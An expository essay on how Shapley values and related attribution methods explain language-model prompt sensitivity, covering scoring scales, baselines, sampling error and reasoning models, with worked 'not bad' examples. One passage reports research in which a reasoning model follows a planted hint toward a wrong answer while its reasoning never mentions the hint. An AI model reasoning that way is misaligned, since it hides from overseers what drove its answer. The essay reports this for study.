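# What Axiomatic Attribution Methods Can and Cannot Tell Us About Prompt Sensitivity

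## Prompt sensitivity and the Shapley value

Axiomatic attribution methods divide a machine-learning model's output among the pieces of its input, using rules that satisfy stated conditions called axioms. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for dividing a group's joint earnings among its players. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the model's rates of change along a path from a reference input to the real one. With a language model, either method gives every word of a prompt a number, and the numbers sum to a quantity computed from the model's answer.

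A language model's answer can change when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Part of the Shapley value's appeal is that it gives each word a number, which seems useful for finding which words caused the change. Whether it can identify them depends on what the numbers measure.

### Tokens, probabilities and equivalent prompts

A language model handles text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the text so far, it assigns next-token probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. A program then picks a token, either at random or by taking the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So if a prompt ends by asking for the letter A or B, the probability of "A" is a fixed function of the exact text before it. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, stresses that this text includes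 line breaks and characters that no reader can see.

Running the same prompt many times is therefore a poor check of prompt sensitivity. A hundred runs show how much the output varies from random sampling, but they all draw from the same distribution, which changes only when the prompt's text changes.

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when its prompt changes, especially when the meaning stays the same. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) defines it to cover changes in wording, ordering and formatting that keep the task equivalent. Keeping the task equivalent is difficult. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 12,000 instructions in eleven versions each and found that instructions with better answers on average also had less spread across their versions. They describe all their rewriting strategies as semantically equivalent, but one adds hedges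 such as "roughly" and another pads the instruction with unrelated background. A model that gives a looser answer when asked for a rough figure is following the prompt, so part of that spread isn't sensitivity to wording.

### How much wording matters

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method that varies only formatting details such as separators, casing and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats. Papers still quote this early figure, including *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

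Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured prompt sensitivity more carefully in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had a model paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, discarded near-copies, and kept only paraphrases that passed two automatic checks of meaning. They then tested 13 models, up to the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 generation, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but individual answers changed a lot. Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts, and on up to 23% of questions the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings.

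Average accuracy can hide prompt sensitivity. On the factual benchmark TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wordings and by majority vote, yet the verdict changed on 23% of the questions. Some changes cancelled each other out, and others were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which accuracy treats the same. Larger models were steadier. For GPT-4.1, the verdict changed on 3% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems.

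Sadrieh put a number on the cancelling. For each question, take the gap between the best and the worst score across wordings, and average these gaps over the questions; call the result the local span. Now average each wording's scores over all questions first, and take the gap between the best wording and the worst; that is the global span. The global span can't exceed the local one, and the share

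$$1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

is the part of the brittleness that no ranking of wordings can explain. Suppose there are two questions and two wordings, and each wording gets exactly one question right, a different one each time. Both wordings score 50%, the global span is zero, the local span is one, and the share is 100%. In four fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, over eleven datasets, Sadrieh found an average share of 54%, with 15% on one dataset and more than 70% on others. Often, then, there is no bad wording as such, only a wording that is bad for a particular question. This is a reason to look at single prompts, which is what attribution does.

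The effect also appears in models that grade other models' answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) tested five such judges on an original grading prompt and four paraphrases of it. Agreement was measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt had an agreement of 0.89. For agreement across the paraphrases, the paper reports 0.24 in one place and 0.40, averaged over types of judge, in another. Human annotators who used the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Some of the drop may still come from changes in meaning. For example, "understandable" in one prompt became "clear and easy to comprehend" in its paraphrase, and a reader can understand a sentence without finding it easy. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100.

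A prompt's layout can affect a model's answers even when its wording doesn't. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models as content moderators and found that Gemma-2-9B, a small model, missed 6% of the violations in one benchmark. Rewording the policy left that rate at 6%, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" raised it to 46%.

Other studies have found little prompt sensitivity. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One was bare, one prescribed an expert role and a method, and one demanded a single letter. The strongest models scored about 97 to 99% under all three, which limits how many of their answers can have changed between right and wrong. GPT-5 got 1.2% wrong under one prompt and 1.4% under another,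 so at most 2.6% of its answers can have changed in this way between the two. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on questions with no answer key, which ask what to deal with first. Across 262 validated paraphrases, it found no statistically reliable shift on average, though individual answers may have flipped. Sensitivity seems to depend on the combination of model and task, and it shrinks where the model nearly always answers correctly.

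### Credit and rewording

Suppose a judge model is asked "Is the response understandable?" and answers "No". We could ask which parts of the prompt account for that answer, or whether the model would have answered "Yes" if the prompt had said "clear and easy to comprehend" instead of "understandable". These are different questions, but they sound alike and people easily confuse them.

Assigning credit and testing a rewording require running different prompts. To assign credit, an analyst removes pieces of the given prompt and observes how the answer changes. Every text the model receives consists of words from the original prompt, plus whatever stands in for the missing ones. The word "comprehend" isn't among them, so the reworded prompt is never run. To learn about rewording, an analyst has to write the other prompt and run it, as Faghih and colleagues did. That shows how the answer changes,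 but not which of the changed words caused it. Words with a lot of credit might turn out to be the ones whose replacement matters most, but only experiments could show this, because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

Mohammadi defines two separate games, one that divides credit for an answer among the words of the prompt and one that divides credit for a change in the answer among edits to the prompt.

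### The formula

A game, in the sense of cooperative game theory, consists of a set of players and a value function. The players are the units that receive credit, such as the words of a prompt. A coalition is a set of players that are present while all the others are absent. The value function $v$ gives every coalition a number. For a prompt, we compute this number by running the model with only the coalition's words in place and scoring its output. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in value when that player joins.

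Marginal contributions depend on who is already there. Shapley's answer was to let the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and average. For $n$ players who together form the set $N$, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over all coalitions $S$ that lack player $i$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after.

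Player $i$ is equally likely to join at any place in the line, so each coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/n$. In a fifty-word prompt, the case in which the other forty-nine words are all present gets 2% of the weight. The remaining 98% goes to prompts with some of those words missing, most of which nobody would ever write. Because $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions, about a quadrillion for fifty words, analysts of long prompts have to estimate the average from a sample.

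Many people who ask how much a word matters have a simpler measure in mind, the leave-one-out effect. This is the change in score from removing one player from the full prompt, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. It is one of the marginal contributions averaged in the Shapley value, with weight $1/n$.

### Four axioms and one rule

Why average in this way and not some other? The usual defence is that the Shapley value follows from conditions that look hard to refuse. Feinberg sets out four of them in lecture notes on the subject:

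- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency: the credits sum to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty one, $\sum_i \phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Game theorists normally set $v(\varnothing)=0$, as in *Advances in Value Theory*. For a language model an analyst has to subtract it, because a model gives some output even when every player is absent.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, the two players get equal credit.
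- Null player: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, player $i$ gets zero.
- Additivity: the credits for the sum of two games are the sums of the credits, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$.

Additivity is the least intuitive of these axioms as a principle of fairness, but it is useful with language models. The log-probability of a two-token answer is the log-probability of the first token plus that of the second given the first. An analyst can therefore attribute each answer token's log-probability separately and add the results.

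Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. (He used three axioms; *Shapley value*, by Sobolev, gives a version that combines completeness and the null-player axiom into one condition.) Any game with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a sum of elementary games, each with some group $T$ and some amount $c$, where a coalition gets $c$ if it contains all of $T$ and nothing otherwise. In an elementary game, the players outside $T$ never change anything, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. The players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by completeness each share is $c/|T|$. By additivity, each player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the elementary games, so the axioms determine it uniquely.

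*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that these axioms determine the Shapley value even when they are imposed only on games made by adding and subtracting the subgames of the game at hand. A subgame is the same game restricted to some of its players. This result largely answers the objection that the axioms constrain a rule across all conceivable games, when the analyst cares about only one prompt.

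A more serious limit is that everything above depends on the value function $v$, which the analyst has to construct. The theorem in Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *The Shapley Value* begins "Given a coalitional game", but a prompt doesn't come with one. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies the method to financial text, argues that the Shapley value is a reliable tool because of the axioms it preserves. Once the value function is fixed, any other division of credit does break at least one of those axioms, but the Shapley value of a badly chosen game satisfies all four just as well. Two analysts who blank out missing words in different ways can get different credits for the same prompt and model, and the theorem applies equally to both results.

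### "Not bad"

Take an invented prompt of two words, "not bad", and a model that classifies it as positive or negative. The score is the log-odds of a positive reading, the natural logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by the probability of "negative". Zero means an even chance, and a score above zero means that "positive" is the likelier answer. Let the model behave like this:

| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of a positive reading |
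|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 50% |
| "not" | −1 | 27% |
| "bad" | −2 | 12% |
| "not" and "bad" | +1 | 73% |

There are two orders of joining. If "not" joins before "bad", it moves the score from 0 to −1, a contribution of −1, and "bad" then moves it from −1 to +1, a contribution of +2. If "bad" joins before "not", it contributes −2, and "not" then lifts the score from −2 to +1, a contribution of +3. The averages are

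$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\frac{-1+3}{2}=+1,\qquad \phi_{\text{bad}}=\frac{-2+2}{2}=0.$$

They sum to +1, the full prompt's score minus the empty prompt's, as completeness requires.

So "bad" has a Shapley value of zero, but deleting it lowers the score from +1 to −1 and flips the model's prediction from positive to negative. Its leave-one-out effect is 2, compared with 3 for "not". The zero therefore doesn't mean that "bad" is irrelevant or safe to edit in this prompt.

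"Bad" gets zero because it lowers the score by 2 when it stands alone and raises it by 2 when "not" is present, and these effects cancel. This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which gives zero to a word that never changes the score but does not imply that every word with zero has no effect. In the elementary games from the proof, "not" by itself accounts for −1, "bad" by itself for −2, and the pair for the +4 needed to reach the total of +1. Symmetry splits the 4 evenly, so "not" gets −1 + 2 = 1 and "bad" gets −2 + 2 = 0. Reporting the 4 separately requires an interaction index, because the Shapley value assigns only one number to each word.

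The leave-one-out effects are also flawed, because they add up to 5 when the prompt scores only 1 above the empty one, so they can't be read as shares of that difference. But they do describe the prompt as it stands, while the Shapley value averages in two prompts the user never typed, "bad" alone and the empty prompt. Mohammadi therefore reports for each piece of a prompt its Shapley value, the effect of removing it, and its effect when it is the only piece present. Neither the Shapley values nor the leave-one-out effects measure the effect of rewording, since the table has no scores for alternatives such as "decent" or "pretty good".

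### What the analyst has to settle beforehand

The four scores in the table were invented for the example. With a real model, someone has to make several decisions before producing the scores.

The Shapley value requires a score that gives each coalition a single number, but a language model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary and may then generate a long text. When there are only two possible answers, the log-odds between them can serve as the score. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the probability of the whole response, and scores a prompt token by how much including it raises that probability.

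The Shapley values also depend on the baseline, the input that the model receives when every player is absent. An absent word could leave a gap or be replaced by a placeholder or a random token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* treats an absent token as one that could have been any token in the vocabulary. The choice matters even if it affects only one row of the table. Suppose a different placeholder changed the score of the empty "not bad" prompt to +1 and left the other three scores alone. The Shapley values would become +0.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad", so "bad", which had no credit before, would now count against the positive reading.

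The analyst must also decide how large the units are and which parts of the prompt count as players. If "not bad" is a single player, it gets the whole +1, and there is no puzzle about "bad". *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) sets these boundaries in advance. It studies how far vision-language models, which answer questions about images, rely on their language prior, the answer that language alone suggests. The players are patches of the image and tokens of the question. The answer instruction and the formatting around the question stay in every coalition, so they can't earn credit, and the value of the empty coalition is subtracted separately for each question. Mohammadi instead counted the instruction's words as players. In one model's answer to a question about two flights, the most influential piece of the prompt was then the letter "B" in "Answer with a single letter, A or B."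 Keeping the instruction fixed would have hidden this and given all the credit to the remaining pieces.

Finally, the Shapley value averages over the orders in which players join the game, not the orders in which words could appear in the prompt. If the players are "not" and "bad", the full prompt reads "not bad" whichever joins first. Because a coalition is a set, it doesn't specify word order. The analyst has to decide whether the remaining words keep their original positions or move together to fill the gaps, and whether position can earn credit of its own. A value function that depends only on which words are present gives "not good, bad" and "not bad, good" the same value.

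## Turning the output into a number, and the error in estimating it

The "not bad" table used log-odds as its score. An analyst who used probabilities instead, with the same model and prompt, would get different credits for both words. With some scores, a word's credit changes sign.

### Scores for a short answer

Before a language model assigns probabilities, it computes a raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then raises $e$ to the power of each logit $z$ and divides by the total, so token $a$ gets the probability

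$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}}.$$

The score can be the answer token's logit $z_a$, its probability $p_a$ or its log-probability $\ln p_a$. If there are two candidate answers, the score can also be the log-odds $\ln(p_a/p_b)$, which equal $z_a-z_b$ because the softmax denominators cancel. A single logit is hard to interpret because it can go up while the token's probability goes down, if other logits go up more.

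Suppose a word raises the probability of an answer. How large the effect looks depends on the scale and on where the probability started:

| Change in probability | On the probability scale | On the log-probability scale | On the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | +0.009 | +2.30 | +2.31 |
| 50% to 60% | +0.100 | +0.18 | +0.41 |
| 99% to 99.9% | +0.009 | +0.009 | +2.31 |

The log-odds here compare the answer with everything else the model might have written. The step from 50% to 60% is eleven times as large as either of the other two steps in probability, but less than a fifth as large in log-odds.

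Log-odds are useful when a model nearly always gives one answer a very high probability. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, "acceptable" had a probability below 10% in 59% of the examples, so most shifts in probability would have looked negligible. The study adds up the probabilities of four tokens for each verdict, such as "Yes" and "Acceptable", before taking the log-odds, so that a switch from "Yes" to "yes" doesn't look like a change in verdict. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on models' internal states, also favors log-odds because they are unaffected by anything that raises the logits of both answers equally.

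But log-odds can mislead when neither answer is likely. If "A" has a probability of 0.1% and "B" has 0.01%, the log-odds of "A" over "B" are 2.3, although the model will almost certainly write something else. This happens often in attribution, because a prompt with half its words missing may no longer read as a question. It helps to check the two answers' combined probability in each coalition.

For "not bad", the choice of score changes the Shapley values as follows:

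| Score | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probability | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| Log-probability | +0.60 | −0.22 |

So "bad" gets no credit, a little positive credit or some negative credit, depending on the score. All three scores rank the four prompts in the same order, so every marginal contribution keeps its sign, but the sizes change. "Bad" lowers the probability of a positive reading from 50% to 12% when it joins first, and raises it from 27% to 73% when it joins second. The rise is larger in probability (0.46 against 0.38), but the fall is larger in log-probability (1.43 against 1.00).

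This also happens outside invented examples. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compared three scores for a simple statistical model: the probability, the log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision. Changing the score could change the sign of a feature's Shapley value and which feature was most important. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to the language model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions. The prompt-token rankings for the logit, log-probability and probability had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with each other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that disagreement may be numerical error, because the attributions for this model often summed to far more or less than they should have.

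The right scale depends on the question, since no scale is neutral. Someone who wants to know how often a model will approve a loan should probably use the probability, while log-odds are the better choice for finding out what pushed the model towards one of two answers.

### Scores for longer text

If the model gives each token of a hundred-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Differences between such numbers are tiny, so analysts usually work with the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. This is the default in the *LLM Attribution Classes* of Captum, an attribution software package. The sum becomes more negative as the text gets longer, so *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the number of tokens.

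This score measures the log-probability of one particular text, so it falls if removing a word leads the model to write "The capital is Paris" instead of "Paris", although the answer is the same. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write a new answer for every coalition and treats the prompt's tokens as voters electing one of the answers. It counts only increases in an answer's probability, which breaks completeness. In "not bad", counting only the increases would give "not" 0.31 and "bad" 0.23, a total of 0.54, although the probability of a positive reading rose by only 0.23.

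Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an introductory post, lists GPT-5 and Claude among the models whose probabilities are unavailable. One can still record which answer the model gives, but then a word that lowers an answer's probability from 90% to 55% appears to have no effect, because that answer is still the most likely one. Another option is to compare the output texts themselves.

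Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, proposed an early method of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into $n$ pieces and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Build the $n$ prompts that each lack exactly one piece.
3. Add random combinations of pieces until the collection reaches a chosen fraction of the $2^n-1$ possible ones.
4. Run the model on each combination and measure how similar its answer is to the original answer.
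5. For each piece, take the average similarity over the combinations that contain it and subtract the average over those that don't.
6. Normalize the results.

TokenSHAP measures the similarity of two answers by turning each into a list of word counts, with more weight on rarer words, and taking the cosine of the angle between the lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when the answers share no words.

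Step 5 computes something other than the Shapley value, although the paper also states the correct formula. If the analyst runs every combination, subtracting plain averages gives every coalition equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition *size* equal weight. The result is essentially the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, which doesn't satisfy completeness. For example, if three words raise the score by 1 only when all are present, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Step 5 gives each word 1/4, so the values sum to 3/4 instead of 1 until step 6 rescales them.

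Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these received lower importance scores than the original words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words. Scores assigned at random also produced a gap of 0.017, where one would expect none, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be an artefact of the test.

I worry more about the similarity score. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" have a cosine similarity of 0.93 on plain word counts. If deleting a word from the prompt turned one answer into the other, that word would get almost no credit for a reversal that could harm someone. "Yes" and "Correct" have a similarity of zero, even though they can give the same answer.

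Many later methods compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. These methods handle synonyms better but still have trouble with negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embeddings failed to place a sentence about polar bear DNA clearly closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. For a question with a definite answer, extracting the answer and scoring that is safer.

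### When the answers are sampled

The log-probability of a fixed text involves no random sampling. A score that depends on a newly generated answer does, unless the analyst switches sampling off, and then the same coalition can get a different value each time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which axioms survive this. They compared four variants:

| Variant | Completeness | Symmetry | Null player |
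|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, new answer at every evaluation | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley formula, one stored answer per coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values within a window of a few neighbouring pieces at a time, keeping everything outside the window in place. It then averages each piece's values over the windows that contain it.

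A "yes" in the top row means only that a word gets zero credit if all its *measured* contributions are zero. Because the answers vary, a word that truly has no effect will still show small measured contributions and will usually get some credit.

Two players are enough to show why completeness fails. The formula uses the value of $\{A\}$ twice, once in $A$'s credit and once in $B$'s. With new answers each time, these are two different numbers, $a$ and $a'$. Likewise $\{B\}$ gets $b$ and $b'$, the full prompt $f$ and $f'$, and the empty prompt $e$ and $e'$. Then

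$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(a-e)+\tfrac12(f-b),\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(b'-e')+\tfrac12(f'-a'),$$

$$\phi_A+\phi_B=\frac{f+f'}{2}-\frac{e+e'}{2}+\frac{a-a'}{2}+\frac{b'-b}{2}.$$

Completeness would require the last two terms to vanish. Suppose the full prompt scores 1 both times and the empty prompt scores 0.2, while $a=0.8$, $a'=0.7$, $b=0.5$ and $b'=0.6$. The credits are then 0.55 and 0.35, which sum to 0.90, but the full prompt scores only 0.80 above the empty one.

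Since $a$ and $a'$ come from the same distribution, their difference is zero on average, and so is the whole leftover. The leftover also shrinks if each value is an average over several answers. With 100 answers per evaluation, it is typically a tenth as large as with one. Naudot and colleagues write that repeated sampling does not restore completeness, which is true of any single run, but the analyst can make the leftover as small as needed by sampling more answers.

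Storing one answer per coalition makes the sum exact immediately, because $a$ and $a'$ are then the same number, but the credits can still be inaccurate. If the stored answer for $\{A\}$ happens to score 0.7 instead of 0.8, $A$'s credit falls by 0.05 and $B$'s rises by 0.05, so the sum stays exact.

For the sliding window, Naudot and colleagues give a counterexample with four players and windows of two. The coalitions $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ are worth 1, the full set is worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Their printed credits (1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0) are computed without the players outside each window, but their algorithm keeps those players. Including them gives credits of 1, 1, 3/4 and 1/2. The conclusion still holds, because the credits sum to 3.25 instead of 2, and $a$ and $c$ get different amounts although they are interchangeable in this game.

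They also tried the variants on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini at a low temperature of 0.2. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The symptoms were the players, and the score was the embedding similarity to the original answer. The stored-answer variant stayed closest to the reference credits, leave-one-out fluctuated the most, and a window of three fell in between. But the reference credits came from a single run of the variant with new answers, so the test measured agreement with a noisy reference. The score may also have missed some changes of diagnosis, since "The patient most likely has malaria" and "The patient most likely has dengue" are similar sentences.

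### Cost and sampling error

An exact calculation needs one run for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, which is 1,024 runs for ten words and about a million for twenty. If every evaluation uses a new answer instead of reusing earlier ones, the number of runs is multiplied by $n$.

The usual shortcut is to shuffle the words $M$ times and average each word's marginal contributions over those $M$ joining orders instead of all of them. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), which uses the same technique on climate simulations, sets out its properties. The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is about

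$$\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of word $i$'s sampled contributions. If all words share the same shuffles, the credits satisfy completeness exactly even after a single shuffle, because the steps from the empty prompt to the full one add up.

A twenty-word prompt needs two runs for the empty and full prompts, which are the same in every shuffle, and at most 19 more per shuffle, so 400 shuffles take at most 7,602 runs. If a word's contributions have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of its estimated credit is $1.2/\sqrt{400}=0.06$, and a 95% interval extends about 0.12 to either side. A word with an estimated credit of 0.10 might therefore have a true credit of zero. Halving the error takes four times as many shuffles, or about 30,400 runs. Mohammadi's word game used 1,000 shuffles.

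*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on financial forecasting, recommends reporting these standard errors and pairing every shuffle with its reverse. In the "not bad" example, "bad" contributes −2 in one order and +2 in the other, so 100 independent shuffles leave a standard error of 0.2, while a single pair gives the exact answer, zero. Pairing helps less in longer prompts, though a word added early in one order is still added late in the other.

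Enouen and colleagues saved time in other ways. They reused earlier answers as guesses for new ones, and looked for important words only inside documents and sentences that had already received a lot of credit. They report cutting the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes.

Randomness in the answers adds to the error. According to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), the number of samples needed grows with the variance of the noise divided by the square of the credit. If each value has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a word's true credit is 0.01, it takes about 800 contributions to bring the standard error down to half the credit, even if the word's effect is the same in every coalition. More shuffles reduce this error only if new answers are generated for them. With stored answers, the estimate converges on the Shapley value of one random set of answers, so an analyst who wants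 the average behaviour has to generate more sets. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) varied the number of random games and the number of shuffles within each game, and found that the differences between games were the main source of error.

None of these errors measures whether the analyst chose the right game. The three credits for "bad", 0, +0.04 and −0.22, are exact, so their standard errors are zero. They differ because the scores differ, and more sampling would not bring them closer. Nor would it remove differences caused by the choice of what replaces an absent word. A small standard error means that the analyst has computed this game's Shapley value precisely, so the only way to learn how much these choices matter is to repeat the calculation with other reasonable ones.

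### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on the prompt both directly and through that reasoning. An analyst who removes words from the prompt therefore has to choose whether to keep the original reasoning or have the model write it again.

Write $x_S$ for the prompt with only the words in $S$ present, $r$ for the original reasoning and $y$ for the answer. The two options are

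$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S)=\ln P(y\mid x_S,r),\qquad v_{\text{new}}(S)=\ln\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid x_S)\,P(y\mid x_S,r').$$

The sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write. Suppose the prompt says that Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more, the model reasons "3 + 4 = 7", and it answers "7". If the reasoning stays fixed, deleting the "3" from the prompt will probably change very little, because "3 + 4 = 7" is still in the model's input. If the model has to reason again, it must do so without the number of apples Ann started with.

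*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) suggests that this pattern is common, based on experiments with small Qwen models. When the models were interrupted after their first reasoning step, fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available, so the models needed the later steps to reach nearly all of them. But when the models were given a completed chain of reasoning, they tended to copy its stated answer instead of working through the steps again. Holding the reasoning fixed can therefore give the prompt almost no credit for an answer that depended completely on the prompt.

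A related mistake is to divide attribution between the prompt and the model's own earlier words, then conclude that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. In the OLMoE experiment, which used short answers, the already generated words received 29% of the total attribution and the question only 25%. Keeping the generated words in place but excluding them from the attribution also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63.

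One could instead score the reasoning along with the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the log-probability of the whole stored response changes when the chosen prompt tokens are masked, then divides that change into credits that sum to it. This requires only two forward runs of the model and one backward pass. The method splits joint effects inside each operation of the network, so the credits aren't Shapley values of the prompt's words. The "3" would now get credit for making "3 + 4" likely. But if the reasoning has a thousand tokens and the answer has one, most of the score concerns how the model phrased its reasoning, and a word that affects only the style could get the most credit.

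Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace credit back through the generated text. For example, an answer might draw 10% of its influence from prompt word $A$ and 90% from a reasoning step, which in turn draws 20% from $A$ and 80% from $B$. Counting only direct influence would give $B$ no credit. Following the links gives $A$ 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% and $B$ 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. To make the shares combine this way, Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero, so the method can't show that a word counted against the answer. They also assume that influence passes along the links in proportion, and they never have the model write different reasoning.

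Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did that experiment in *Thought Branches*. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one a reasoning text that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. So the hint had acted partly by gradually biasing the reasoning. An attribution that holds all of the reasoning fixed would credit that influence to the reasoning and might give the hint very little.

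Fixed reasoning is still the right choice for some questions. Wei and colleagues wanted to explain the particular text a user sees, so they removed one sentence at a time from the prompt or the reasoning and measured the log-probability of each later sentence. This takes about one run per sentence. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, a 2023 post, used Shapley values inside a fixed chain because leave-one-out effects miss repetition. If a number appears three times and the model goes by the majority, deleting any one copy has little effect, while the Shapley value gives each copy a third of the credit. The same post changed a number in GPT-4's reasoning and had the model rewrite everything after it. In 68% of the cases where the original answer had been correct, the model recovered from the error and its final answer was still correct. A calculation on a fixed text could not have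 shown this recovery.

Regenerating the reasoning takes much more compute than keeping it fixed. With 100 reasoning texts for each of the 7,602 coalitions in the twenty-word example, the model would have to write 760,200 texts, while the fixed version needs 7,602 scoring runs. Even 100 texts estimate a probability near 50% only to within about ten percentage points either way. If the answer never appears in those texts, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity. With regenerated reasoning, it's therefore often more practical to use the plain probability as the score and to make whole sentences, rather than words, the players.

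## What stands in for a missing word

To score a coalition, an analyst has to give the model something in place of the missing words, but no word can represent the absence of a word. Even an empty prompt is an input that produces an answer. The credits sum to the full prompt's score minus the baseline's, so they explain how the model's output on the full prompt differs from its output on a text the analyst chose.

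Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, build their account of Shapley values on this point. They treat an attribution as a contrastive explanation of why the model gave this output instead of the one it gives for the reference input. They take the idea from cognitive psychology, where several authors argue that people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, the student probably wants to know what kept it from an A−, so the references should be submissions that got an A− rather than all submissions.

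### "Not bad" compared with "very good"

The "not bad" example assumed that a prompt with neither word has log-odds of 0. Keep the model and the prompt, but let "very" stand in for a missing "not" and "good" for a missing "bad". The baseline is then "very good". With invented scores again:

| Players present | Text the model receives | Log-odds of a positive reading |
|---|---|---|
| neither | "very good" | +3 |
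| "not" | "not good" | −2 |
| "bad" | "very bad" | −3 |
| "not" and "bad" | "not bad" | +1 |

If "not" joins first, it moves the score from +3 to −2, and if it joins second, from −3 to +1. "Bad" moves it from +3 to −3 or from −2 to +1. So

$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\frac{-5+4}{2}=-0.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{bad}}=\frac{-6+3}{2}=-1.5.$$

The credit for "not" fell from +1 to −0.5, and the credit for "bad" fell from 0 to −1.5. The new credits sum to −2, the score of "not bad" minus the score of "very good". Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the model scores "not bad" as positive rather than neutral, and it gives all the credit to "not". The second explains why "not bad" scores lower than "very good", and it attributes most of the difference to "bad".

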